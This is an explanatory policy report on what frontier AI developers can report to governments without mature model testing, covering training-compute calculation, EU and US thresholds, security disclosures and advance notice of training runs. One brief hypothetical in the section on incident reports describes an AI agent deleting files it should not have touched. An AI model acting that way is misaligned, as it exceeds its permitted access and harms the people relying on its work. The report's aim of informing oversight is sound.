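# Which facts about frontier AI development can be reported without mature evaluation science

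## What developers can report, and which reports depend on testing

Frontier AI models are the most advanced general-purpose AI models, the kind that run chatbots and coding assistants. Only a few companies, known as frontier developers, train them. Lawmakers usually identify these companies by the amount of computing that goes into a model, and sometimes by revenue or spending as well. Governments want information from them before a new model reaches the public. A company can find some of this information in its own records, such as when a training run started, how many chips it used and who can copy the finished model. Finding out whether the model would help a novice build a biological weapon requires testing, and the methods for such tests are still immature.

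### How developers make a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages that overlap in practice. Developers begin by collecting and cleaning training data, an immense number of examples from across the internet. They then pre-train the model on billions or trillions of pieces of text, images or audio, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Some developers own the chips, while others rent them from a compute provider. Building a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

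The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units, and its weights are the strengths of the connections between those units. When the model gets something wrong during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly, and these adjustments add up to what the model has learned. The weights are stored as numbers in computer files. Anyone with a copy of the files and suitable hardware can run the model, so stealing the weights is almost the same as stealing the product.

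After pre-training, developers refine the model in post-training. They train it further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. Post-training takes less computing than pre-training but much more human labor. Recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training, and from extra computing when the model is used, rather than from bigger models alone. Developers typically alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results.

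Evaluations are tests of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. Some resemble a school exam with an answer key. In others, known as red-teaming, testers act as attackers and look for flaws or dangerous behavior.

Finally, the developer connects the model to other software (a chat window, web access, filters that block harmful requests) and puts it to use. Internal deployment, meaning use by the company's own staff, often comes before release. Release gives outsiders access to the model, either through the company's servers or, for "open-weight" models, by letting them download the weights.

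### Why governments depend on developers

Almost all frontier AI development happens on private premises, and companies have ordinary commercial reasons to keep quiet about it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, policymakers and the public know little about how companies develop, safeguard, evaluate and deploy most advanced models, and they know least about models used only internally. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, describes the extreme case, in which a developer could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model without officials knowing that it existed.

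Even counting the companies is difficult. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a reporting rule in the Federal Register, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The bureau said the government needed to know how many American companies were developing such models, planned to, or had the hardware to do so. It had already sent companies a mandatory survey in January, but its published estimate was that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds. Confidentiality may explain some of the vagueness, since the law protects survey answers, but the range is wide given how few companies were candidates.

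In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues named three building blocks for regulating frontier models: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting requirements that let regulators see what developers are doing, and ways to make companies comply. They listed four ways for regulators to get information: voluntary disclosure by companies, legally required reporting, audits by regulators or third parties, and legal protection for whistleblowers. They wanted oversight to cover development because thieves can steal a model before its release, and because developers use models internally and have crowdworkers test them before most customers get access.

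Anderljung and colleagues also acknowledged that the field lacked robust and comprehensive methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities. They still thought governments could consider increasing visibility into frontier AI development immediately, while licensing would need stronger evidence of large-scale risk. This sequence works only if some of the information is useful before good tests exist.

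### Two questions about any reported item

To identify facts that can be reported without mature evaluation science, one can ask two questions about each item on a reporting list. Does stating it require testing the model? Can an outsider check it against a record that the developer did not write and cannot easily change?

Whether a developer can report a fact without testing a model is a separate question from whether an outsider can check the report. A company can report a data center's location without running a model, and an outsider can compare the statement with planning documents or an aerial photograph. The number of people who work on safety needs no test either, but it can be hard to check because the company decides who counts as a safety researcher. An inspector who obtained the payroll would see job titles and salaries, but not how people spend their days.

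A test score depends on choices about how to run the test, but anyone with access to the same model can rerun it and compare the results. This may take an afternoon for a released model. For an unreleased model, outsiders need the developer's permission or a legal right of access. Without either, they have to rely on the company's account of its own test.

A matching rerun is good evidence that the developer reported its number honestly, but it does not establish that the test measured the danger people were worried about, because a badly designed test can produce the same wrong result twice.

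Reports can also draw on new records. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that developers host outside evaluators. They would examine, at a minimum, how the company monitors the AI agents it runs internally, what security controls and permissions apply to those agents, and how well aligned the models are. The evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep editorial control, with redactions only for narrowly defined sensitive material. Much of this work would not involve testing a model. For example, an evaluator inside the company could read the permission settings and check them against the company's public statements.

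Developers can report a training run while it is still a plan and there is no model to test. At that stage, facts such as a chip count or a start date may be the only available evidence of what the model will be able to do. They are at best a hint of its capabilities, which are what governments mostly care about, so a government that collected only such facts could still miss a dangerous model. The minimum reporting list in *The Closing Window* covers capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles. Only capabilities require a test, and the paper warns that benchmarks often fail to capture the important ones.

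### The list in Executive Order 14110

The best-known official list is in section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30, 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). In it, he directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The definition depended on capability. It covered large, broadly trained models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

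Under that definition alone, a company would have had to test its model to learn whether it had to report on it. The drafters avoided this by adding a compute threshold, which a developer could check against its own logs. Until the Secretary set other technical conditions, the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences.

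Companies first had to report their ongoing or planned activities in training, developing or producing such models. This needs no test. How well an outsider can check it depends largely on whether the run has begun. A run in progress draws electricity and, on rented chips, produces invoices. A plan exists only in the company's own documents, and managers can change it next week. (The Commerce Department's proposed rule would have had companies give notice each quarter of runs planned for the following six months.)

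They also had to describe the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected the training process and, separately, the weights. A company can do this without testing the model, using its records of who holds keys to the building, which accounts can read which files, and what the monitoring software logs. An inspector can then check the description against what is on the site.

A developer can report who owns the weights without running any tests, and others can check the report against contracts and corporate filings. The order also covers possession, which is harder to establish. A company can list the copies it knows about, but a thief can copy a file without removing the original, so neither the company nor anyone checking the list can be sure it is complete.

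Red-team results were the only item on the companies' list that clearly depended on testing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, was to write guidance on how to conduct the tests. Until it did, companies were to report the results of any red-teaming they had already done in four areas: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Two companies could both comply fully with results that no one could compare, and a company that had done no testing had no results to report.

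Even reports about testing include facts that can be stated without a test. A developer can report from its files which tests it ran, on what dates, on which version of the model, and with how many testers. It can also report that it never ran a biological test, and a government might learn more from that than from a reassuring score.

The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its existence, location and total computing power. Reporting these facts does not require testing a model. The initial threshold was 10^20 operations per second in one data center. A cluster exactly at that threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26 operations; real runs are slower. Cluster reports would have helped check developers' reports, because when a developer rents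 its chips, the cluster owner's report is a second record of roughly the same activity. Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers.

Officials had some legal power to check what they received. The Defense Production Act, on which the order relied, lets the President inspect books, records and premises and take sworn testimony. The Federal Register proposal set out a milder procedure, in which the company would email a notification, the bureau would send questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release for the rule, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), lists development activities, cybersecurity measures and red-team outcomes together, without indicating that some might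 be more trustworthy than others.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, along with 77 other presidential actions, in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). In June 2026 he signed a new order on frontier models, which NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) described as relying on companies' voluntary cooperation. The order's text rules out using the testing framework to create mandatory licensing or preclearance. JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports that developers may give the government access to "covered frontier models" 30 days before release, and that officials are to build a classified process for benchmarking cyber capabilities, which will help them decide which models are covered. Officials therefore have to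 test models before they know which ones the framework applies to, whereas under Biden's order a number in the developer's logs determined who had to report.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) offers proposals to inform reporting duties under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

### Lists by topic

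The order's list, like most others, was organized by topic. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out a fuller list, also organized by topic, partly to bring order to the various reporting schemes then appearing. It proposes eight items in three categories. The last column below, which is not from the paper, shows whether reporting each item depends on testing.

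| Category | What the developer would report | Does stating it need a test of the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Development and deployment | Technical details of current systems | Only for claims about capabilities |
| Development and deployment | Current and upcoming training runs | No |
| Development and deployment | Current and expected uses, with usage statistics | No |
| Risks and harms | Risk assessments before and after deployment | Yes, for the evaluation results in them |
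| Risks and harms | Harms, incidents and near misses | No, though finding the cause may |
| Risks and harms | Dangerous capabilities | Yes, unless real use reveals them first |
| Mitigations | Alignment techniques and safeguards | Not to describe them, but yes to show that they work |
| Mitigations | Security standards, screening, audits and review procedures | No |

Every category contains both kinds of information. A file on "risks and harms", for example, would contain a log of past events and estimates of possible future ones, and the heading would not help a regulator judge how much to trust either.

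Kolt and colleagues chose their categories for a different purpose, which was to decide who should receive a report. Details of development are commercially sensitive and would go only to governments. Information on risks and mitigations would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute reports of their own. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that the three categories overlap. An alignment technique is both part of how a company builds a model and a way of reducing its risks, so it is unclear whether competitors should see it.

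### Where the line blurs

Some reports are hard to sort by whether they need a test, and the most important of these concern security. A developer can report from its records that it encrypts the model's weights and that a certain number of employees can read them. Whether these controls are adequate depends on who might attack, since a company that keeps out ordinary criminals may be unable to stop a foreign intelligence service. The natural way to find out is to hire people to try to break in. This tests the company rather than the model, so the weaknesses of AI evaluation do not apply, but the developer cannot get the result from its existing records. The Commerce Department wanted this kind of answer because its officials hoped to determine which models were secure enough to go into products essential to national defense, and a list of controls does not settle that by itself.

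Safeguards inside the product raise a similar difficulty. A developer can report, as a fact about its software, that it has installed a filter against questions about nerve agents, but someone has to test the filter with the model running behind it to find out whether it stops a determined user.

Incident reports begin with observations but can also include conclusions that depend on testing. For example, an employee who notices that an AI agent has deleted files it should not have touched can record the time and the damage. Engineers may have to recreate the incident several times before they can attribute it to the model rather than to the instructions or the surrounding software. Training records also combine observations with test results. Developers alternate between post-training and evaluation, so a log may record that a run ended on a certain day because the model had passed its tests.

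Officials can avoid some of this by asking narrower questions. For example, they can ask how many accounts can read the weights, which a company can check in its access logs, instead of whether its access controls are adequate, which calls for an opinion. But narrower questions can miss other weaknesses. A company may truthfully report ten accounts when every one of them has a weak password.

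## Training compute: how it is calculated and what it shows

Most frontier AI laws depend on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform in training a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for decimals. (FLOP/s is a measure of speed, the number of these operations per second.) A developer can calculate the total without testing the model, either from the model's design and the amount of training data or from the chips used and how long they ran.

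### Counting from the model

Text reaches a language model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token the model first makes a prediction, in what engineers call the forward pass. This takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. (Parameters are, for this purpose, the same thing as weights.) In the backward pass the training algorithm works out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

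training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The calculation counts only active parameters because many recent models send each token through only part of the network. If a model has two trillion parameters but uses 400 billion of them on any given token, counting all two trillion would overstate its training compute by a factor of five.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how companies should apply the EU's AI Act, include this formula as an approximation for some large language models that use the standard transformer design and have every parameter active. The formula leaves out the computation needed to relate the tokens in a long passage to one another, which the Commission considers negligible if the model is large enough. For other designs, the developer multiplies the number of passes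 in training by the number of operations in each pass.

A token counts each time the model is trained on it. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a model went through the same 61 billion tokens 164 times, so the correct token count is about ten trillion. A developer that entered the size of the dataset instead would report less than a hundredth of the true total.

### Counting from the hardware

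The other calculation needs no knowledge of the model at all:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

The chip count and hours come from the cluster's job-scheduling software or a cloud provider's bills. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer does the calculation for each period and adds the results.

The share of peak achieved, or utilization, is harder to determine. Chips are idle much of the time while they wait for data or for other chips, and any error in this figure produces a proportional error in the total. The Commission assumes 50 percent in its examples. It also tells developers to exclude recomputation, in which chips recalculate intermediate results that were discarded to save memory. The chips' own counters include those operations, so a developer that uses them to measure utilization needs to subtract the recomputation.

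A chip's peak speed is higher when it works with less precise numbers. The Commission's example for Nvidia's H100 uses 989 trillion operations per second, but the chip can perform about twice as many in 8-bit arithmetic. The Commission counts all operations equally, regardless of precision, so someone who knew the chips and the dates but not the number format could be wrong by a factor of two.

### A worked example

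Take an invented model with 400 billion active parameters (4 × 10^11) and 40 trillion training tokens (4 × 10^13). From the model:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Suppose the developer trained the model on 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s and running at 40 percent of that speed. Together the chips perform 2 × 10^19 useful operations per second, so they need 4.8 million seconds, or about 56 days, to reach the same total.

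The developer then uses another 5 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning. That is only about 5 percent of the original run, but it brings the total to 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP, above the 10^26 threshold in American rules.

Reinforcement learning does not fit the six-operation formula very well. The model has to write its answers before it can learn from them, and writing takes about two operations per active parameter per token, on top of the six for training. At eight operations, 5 × 10^24 FLOP is enough for about 1.6 trillion tokens. If the developer trains on only one answer in ten, each token it trains on takes about 26 operations per active parameter. The six-operation formula, applied only to those tokens, would miss more than three-quarters of the compute.

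The hypothetical model exceeds the 10^26 FLOP threshold by 1 percent, well within the uncertainty of the estimate. If utilization were 35 percent instead of 40, the same chips over the same 56 days would have done 8.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the model would stay under the threshold even with the reinforcement learning. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent of the reported figure. For a reported 1.01 × 10^26, the true value could be between about 7 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26. This margin hardly matters under the EU's threshold, which the model exceeds about tenfold, but a developer applying the same margin to a 10^26 threshold could honestly report a figure on either side of it.

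Two calculations are useful to an inspector because they draw on different records. Suppose the developer reported 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the cloud provider had billed it for 50,000 chips for 56 days. The chips would have run at about 8 percent of peak, and the inspector would have good reason to ask whether the run went very badly or the chips were also doing something else.

No government routinely verifies training compute independently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on figures that companies reported. None had an independent technical way to check a reported total or to check that a company had disclosed all its training runs.

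### What the rules count

The EU's AI Act and the Commission's guidelines use two thresholds for training compute. The Commission treats 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is "general-purpose", provided the model can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks. The total is cumulative and, under recital 111 of the Act, includes pre-training, synthetic data generation, fine-tuning and anything else intended to make the model more capable before deployment. Developers report the figure to two significant digits and explain how they calculated it.

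Executive Order 14110 had no such clause. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) concludes that the order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted at all. If it didn't, the invented model's total would have been 9.6 × 10^25 operations, and its developer would not have had to report it.

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, at least one model with 10^26 FLOP (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). Developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year have stricter duties. The statute's definition of a frontier model counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, so it covers the hypothetical model.

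The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill that Representative Obernolte introduced in July, sets the same threshold of 10^26 operations and also counts compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other substantial modification" the developer applies to an earlier model. Elsewhere, the bill defines a substantial modification as a significant change in how a model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Such changes need not involve any training, and it is hard to see how a developer would count them in operations. The clause on counting compute does not mention synthetic data.

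In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the modified model as its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission set the threshold as a fraction because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. It acknowledged that few modifications currently reach the threshold.

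If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the threshold becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, when the original model is in the systemic-risk class. Suppose an outside company applies 5 × 10^24 FLOP of its own reinforcement learning to the finished invented model. If it knows the original total, its threshold is about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, far more than it used. If it doesn't know the total and cannot estimate it, it exceeds the lower threshold and takes on the duties of a systemic-risk provider. Developers that keep their training compute secret can therefore leave their customers with duties they would not otherwise have.

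### Synthetic data, discarded runs, distillation and merging

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate this text toward training compute, including the compute spent on discarded samples. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer keeps the best 10, all 100 count. The Commission excludes publicly accessible synthetic data because a developer may be unable to distinguish it from other text on the internet. Read literally, this exclusion lets a developer lower its total by publishing the data it generated.

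The Commission's total excludes failed experiments, evaluations and red-teaming. It also excludes computing that improves a model only through lessons people learned from it, which covers most exploratory research. These exclusions are reasonable for a figure that describes one model, but they mean the figure can be a small share of the company's computing. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) cites the organization's earlier estimate that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and adds that other laboratories show the same pattern.

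It is less clear whether to count computing lost to a crash in the middle of a run. Suppose the developer loses two days of training and restarts from a saved copy. Multiplying its chips by the whole length of the run includes the lost days, while counting the tokens behind the finished model leaves them out. The Commission's general rule is to count computing that contributed to the model's capabilities, which suggests excluding the lost days. A regulator comparing two companies' figures would want to know how each handled this.

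Distillation creates a much larger gap. A developer uses a large "parent" model to teach a small one, which gains much of the parent's ability with a fraction of the computing. The Commission does not count the computing that trained the parent. Suppose the invented model is the parent and writes two trillion tokens, which takes 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on those tokens takes another 3.6 × 10^23. The small model's total is about 2 × 10^24, a fifth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, although it could not exist without a training run fifty times that size. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) leaves open whether the large model's training belongs in the small model's total.

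When a developer merges two models by averaging their weights, the Commission adds up the training compute of both, even though the merging itself takes almost no computation. Merging two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, both below the EU's threshold, therefore produces a model counted at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above it. If both models began as copies of the same base model, simple addition would count the base model's compute twice, and the Commission's guidelines have no specific instruction for this case.

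None of these choices is obviously wrong, so two honest developers can follow different rules and report very different totals for the same model. A total is therefore of little use to a government without a list of what it includes.

### Compute as a sign of capability

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) calls training compute a useful proxy for capability because models trained with more compute tend to do better on benchmarks. The Commission also favors it because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number that developers can estimate fairly easily.

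GPT-5 is the best-known exception. Earlier generations of OpenAI's GPT models each used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 very likely used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5, even though it was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search. This is an outside estimate, because OpenAI has not published either figure.

Epoch AI attributes this to changes in post-training. Until recently, most language models used about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in post-training. Around September 2024, researchers developed new methods for "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, these methods let a developer cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a developer that would have spent $200 million on pre-training and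 $2 million on post-training could instead spend $20 million and $2 million. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken experiments, data and time that it did not have, and competitors such as Anthropic were ahead in coding.

A regulator who had only the two training totals would have ranked the models in the wrong order. GPT-5 may well have cost more to develop in total, since OpenAI's spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. But the extra money went on experiments that the legal definitions leave out.

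Models trained with large amounts of compute can also disappoint. According to Epoch AI, Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times as much training compute as GPT-4 but did not clearly beat the best models from competing laboratories. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Epoch AI analyst Josh You, who believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models.

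Epoch AI doubts that the GPT-5 pattern will last. While post-training was a small share of training compute, developers could scale it up without raising the total much. At recent growth rates, that share will soon be large enough that scaling up post-training raises the total substantially, and Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to take more training compute than GPT-4.5. If that is right, ranking models by compute will become more informative again, as long as the rules count post-training.

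Training compute also becomes a weaker proxy because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less of it. People disagree about how fast this happens, and the rate makes a large difference to a fixed threshold. If the compute needed for a given level of capability fell threefold every year, a level that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today would take 10^25 in just over two years. If it fell by a factor of 1.5 every year, the same drop would take nearly six years.

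Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an algorithmic gain. In a forum exchange titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, one commenter points out that Gopher, an older DeepMind model, matched Cerebras-GPT and Pythia on a test of everyday reasoning with about a tenth of the compute, although nothing in Gopher's paper obviously explained the difference. The commenter sees larger gains in newer models such as DeepSeek's R1, but concedes that some of these come from distillation or human data labeling. The reply was that the disputed research, including Epoch AI's paper, covered only innovations from 2012 to the first half of 2023. The commenter says that an AI model wrote most of their case, but the Gopher comparison still complicates any estimate of a single annual rate of algorithmic progress, because the gap does not match any dated invention.

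The US House of Representatives bill would require an official to review the 10^26 threshold at least every two years, taking account of advances in algorithms and hardware, but would allow the official only to raise it. Better algorithms are an argument for lowering the threshold, because they bring dangerous capabilities within reach of smaller training runs.

Finally, a model can become more useful after training ends. A developer can let it reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best attempt. Both use more compute for inference, which means running the finished model, and leave the training total unchanged. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing threshold rules and found that all of them impose duties based on training compute and none based on inference compute. Inference is also becoming more efficient. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the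 capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Compute as a screen

Defenders of compute thresholds can accept nearly all of this criticism, because they want thresholds only for deciding which models to examine first. A government cannot examine every model, so it needs an easy way to choose among them, preferably before training ends. *Beyond Training* criticizes thresholds but concludes that they remain "a useful pre-screen" for potentially capable models at the training stage. It also notes that some writers who favor thresholds want them combined with capability evaluations and monitoring after release.

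The EU's rules treat training compute as what the Commission calls "an imperfect proxy". The developer of a model over the 10^25 line can use test results, or forecasts of them, to argue that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission can also put a model below the line in the systemic-risk class on other grounds. The compute figure therefore determines only whether the developer or the Commission has to act first, and both routes depend on evidence about capabilities, much of it from tests.

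A compute threshold used as a screen can cover too many models. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a threshold set at the frontier soon falls well below it. The first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. In Epoch AI's projection from that May, the number of models above that threshold reaches about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its cautious and aggressive scenarios for 2030 give 61 and 528, so the middle figure is too uncertain to base staffing plans on. These counts also treat a base model and its post-trained versions as one model, so a law that required a report on each version would produce more reports than the counts indicate.

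The EU has this problem sooner because its threshold is ten times lower. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating the threshold despite requests from experts and EU governments. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026), relying on press accounts of an internal note, reported that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year.

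Officials can raise a threshold that catches too many models, but missing a dangerous model is a worse problem, and lowering the threshold may not solve it. A commenter in the online discussion *How to update if pre-training is dead* estimates that DeepSeek-R1-0528, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training. The formula gives a similar figure, 3.3 × 10^24, for 37 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens. That is about a third of the EU's threshold and, by the commenter's estimate, at least 100 times less than GPT-4.5. A government could lower its threshold far enough to catch such a model, but it would then also collect reports on many harmless ones.

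A compute threshold is a good way to find the largest training runs, which for now still produce many of the models that governments worry about. It gives no assurance about models below the threshold, so a government using it would need another way to learn about distilled models and models with unusually heavy post-training.

### What outsiders can estimate

Developers of closed models have largely stopped publishing training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI maintains the main public database, and its *Models over 1e25 FLOP* labels each estimate by its reliability. The table lists some of these estimates alongside less formal ones.

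| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | about 3 × 10^24, pre-training only | Active parameters and tokens, in a forum comment |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.6 × 10^25 | Benchmark scores; Epoch AI labels it low-precision |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Anthropic's remarks about cost; Epoch AI's range is 1.1 × 10^25 to 10^26 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with earlier Claude models; Epoch AI labels it speculative |
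| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's largest known run as of July 2026 |
| Claude Mythos | about 10^27 | Assumed chips, duration and utilization, in a forum comment |

Some of these estimates depend on benchmark scores. When Epoch AI has nothing better, it estimates the compute that would normally produce a model's scores. This is a sensible way to fill a gap in a database, but the resulting figure isn't independent evidence of what the model can do. Compute is usually easier to establish than capability, but the reverse is true for released closed models, because anyone with an account can test them while their developers keep the compute secret.

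A developer can disclose useful information about training compute without giving an exact figure. Anthropic told the writer Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, in a correction that Willison quotes on his blog. This statement places the model below a 10^26 FLOP threshold and gives competitors very little information, but readers have only the company's word for it.

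There is little public evidence about the training compute of the closed models of 2026. The Claude Mythos figure comes from a comment under *My picture of the present in AI*, which uses the hardware formula. The commenter assumes that Anthropic devoted about 300 megawatts of chips to the run, enough for a combined peak of 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. Three months at 40 percent of that peak gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The arithmetic is correct, but every input is a guess, and Anthropic has not published the actual figure. Halving the length of the run and assuming 16-bit arithmetic lowers the result to about 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

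Outsiders know more about a company's total stock of chips, which limits how much compute any one training run could use. Epoch AI put Anthropic's computing capacity at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of 1.19 million H100 chips, with a 90 percent interval from 842,000 to 1.7 million, based on financial filings, electrical power figures and analysts' estimates. If Anthropic had used all of them for one three-month run, at 40 percent of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the run would have reached nearly 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic surely did not do this, since it also had to serve customers and run experiments, but no public figure shows how it divided the chips.

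Outsiders can be fairly sure that the largest 2026 models are above the American threshold of 10^26, because even if an estimate of 10^27 is several times too high, the true figure is still over the threshold. They cannot be as sure about a model like the invented one, which passes the threshold by 1 percent, or about a small model that learned from a much larger one. For those, a government needs the developer's training logs.

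## Training-run dates and advance notice

A developer's training logs also record when a run started, stopped and finished. The developer can report most of these dates without running tests or doing arithmetic, and it knows the start date before the model exists.

### What a developer knows before a run starts

A large training run uses tens of thousands of chips at once, so the developer has to reserve them, approve the budget and prepare the data well beforehand. The blogger thezvi read Anthropic's stock-market prospectus and, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Commitments that large show that Anthropic expects to train and run large models for years, but not when any particular run will happen. That date can usually be found in an internal approval with a chip reservation attached.

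Eight dates cover most of what a government might ask for: the planned start, the actual start, the day the compute total passes a legal threshold, any pause, any restart, the end, the first use inside the company, and the release. Only the release is visible to everyone. Job-scheduling software records starts, pauses and restarts, and access records show when staff began using the model. The threshold date has to be calculated from a running total of compute, so an error in the total can make the date wrong.

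The planned start date is the most useful of these dates for early warning and the hardest to check. But once a company has filed it with someone outside the company, that person can later compare it with the actual start date.

### Two notice systems

The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required companies to report each quarter on any training runs above 10^26 operations planned for the next six months, and to answer follow-up questions within 30 days. A company that had reported a run but had nothing more to declare would have had to file nil reports for several quarters before it could stop. These would have been of some use, because when a company files nothing, officials cannot tell whether it has no plans or has ignored the rule. A nil report puts the company's claim in writing, and officials may later find that the claim was false.

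The proposal seems never to have taken effect. It depended on Biden's executive order, which President Trump revoked about four months after the department published the proposal. There is no sign of a final rule or a formal withdrawal.

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act ties the deadline for notice to events instead. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the 10^25 FLOP threshold or of learning that the model will meet it. Recital 112 explains that the second condition exists because developers allocate computing in advance, so they can know before training ends whether a model will meet the threshold.

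That second condition moves the deadline back into the planning stage, but applying it depends on what the company knew and when. A developer could say that it might have canceled the run, or that it expected the run to fail, and wait to give notice until the total passed 10^25. This would be a poor excuse if the planned total was ten times the threshold, but a better one if it was 1.1 × 10^25.

### A calendar for the invented run

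The invented model from the discussion of training compute illustrates what the two systems would have delivered. Its pre-training took 56 days on 50,000 chips and used 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and reinforcement learning added 5 × 10^24. Suppose managers approve the run on January 4, 2027, and it starts on March 1. Suppose also that reinforcement learning begins as soon as pre-training ends and takes 29 days on 5,000 of the chips, and that the company releases the model on August 2. Finally, suppose the quarterly American filings are due on the 15th of January, April, July and October.

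| Date in 2027 | Event | Days before release |
|---|---|---|
| January 4 | Managers approve the run and reserve the chips | 210 |
| January 15 | Commerce proposal: the quarterly filing lists the run | 199 |
| January 18 | Article 52: deadline if the clock starts at approval | 196 |
| March 1 | Pre-training starts | 154 |
| March 6 | The total passes 10^25 FLOP | 149 |
| March 20 | Article 52: deadline if the clock starts at the threshold | 135 |
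| April 25 | Pre-training ends | 99 |
| May 19 | The total passes 10^26 FLOP | 75 |
| May 24 | Reinforcement learning ends | 70 |
| June 1 | Staff begin using the model | 62 |
| July 3 | Trump's June 2026 order: voluntary government access | 30 |
| August 2 | Release | 0 |

The chips perform about 1.7 × 10^24 operations a day, so the run passes the EU's threshold on its sixth day. Even if the developer waited until then and took the full two weeks allowed, it would have to notify the Commission with nearly two-thirds of pre-training left. At best, both systems give more than six months' notice of release and about six weeks' notice of the start of training. If the Commerce Department sent its questions on January 22, it would have the answers by February 21, eight days before training began.

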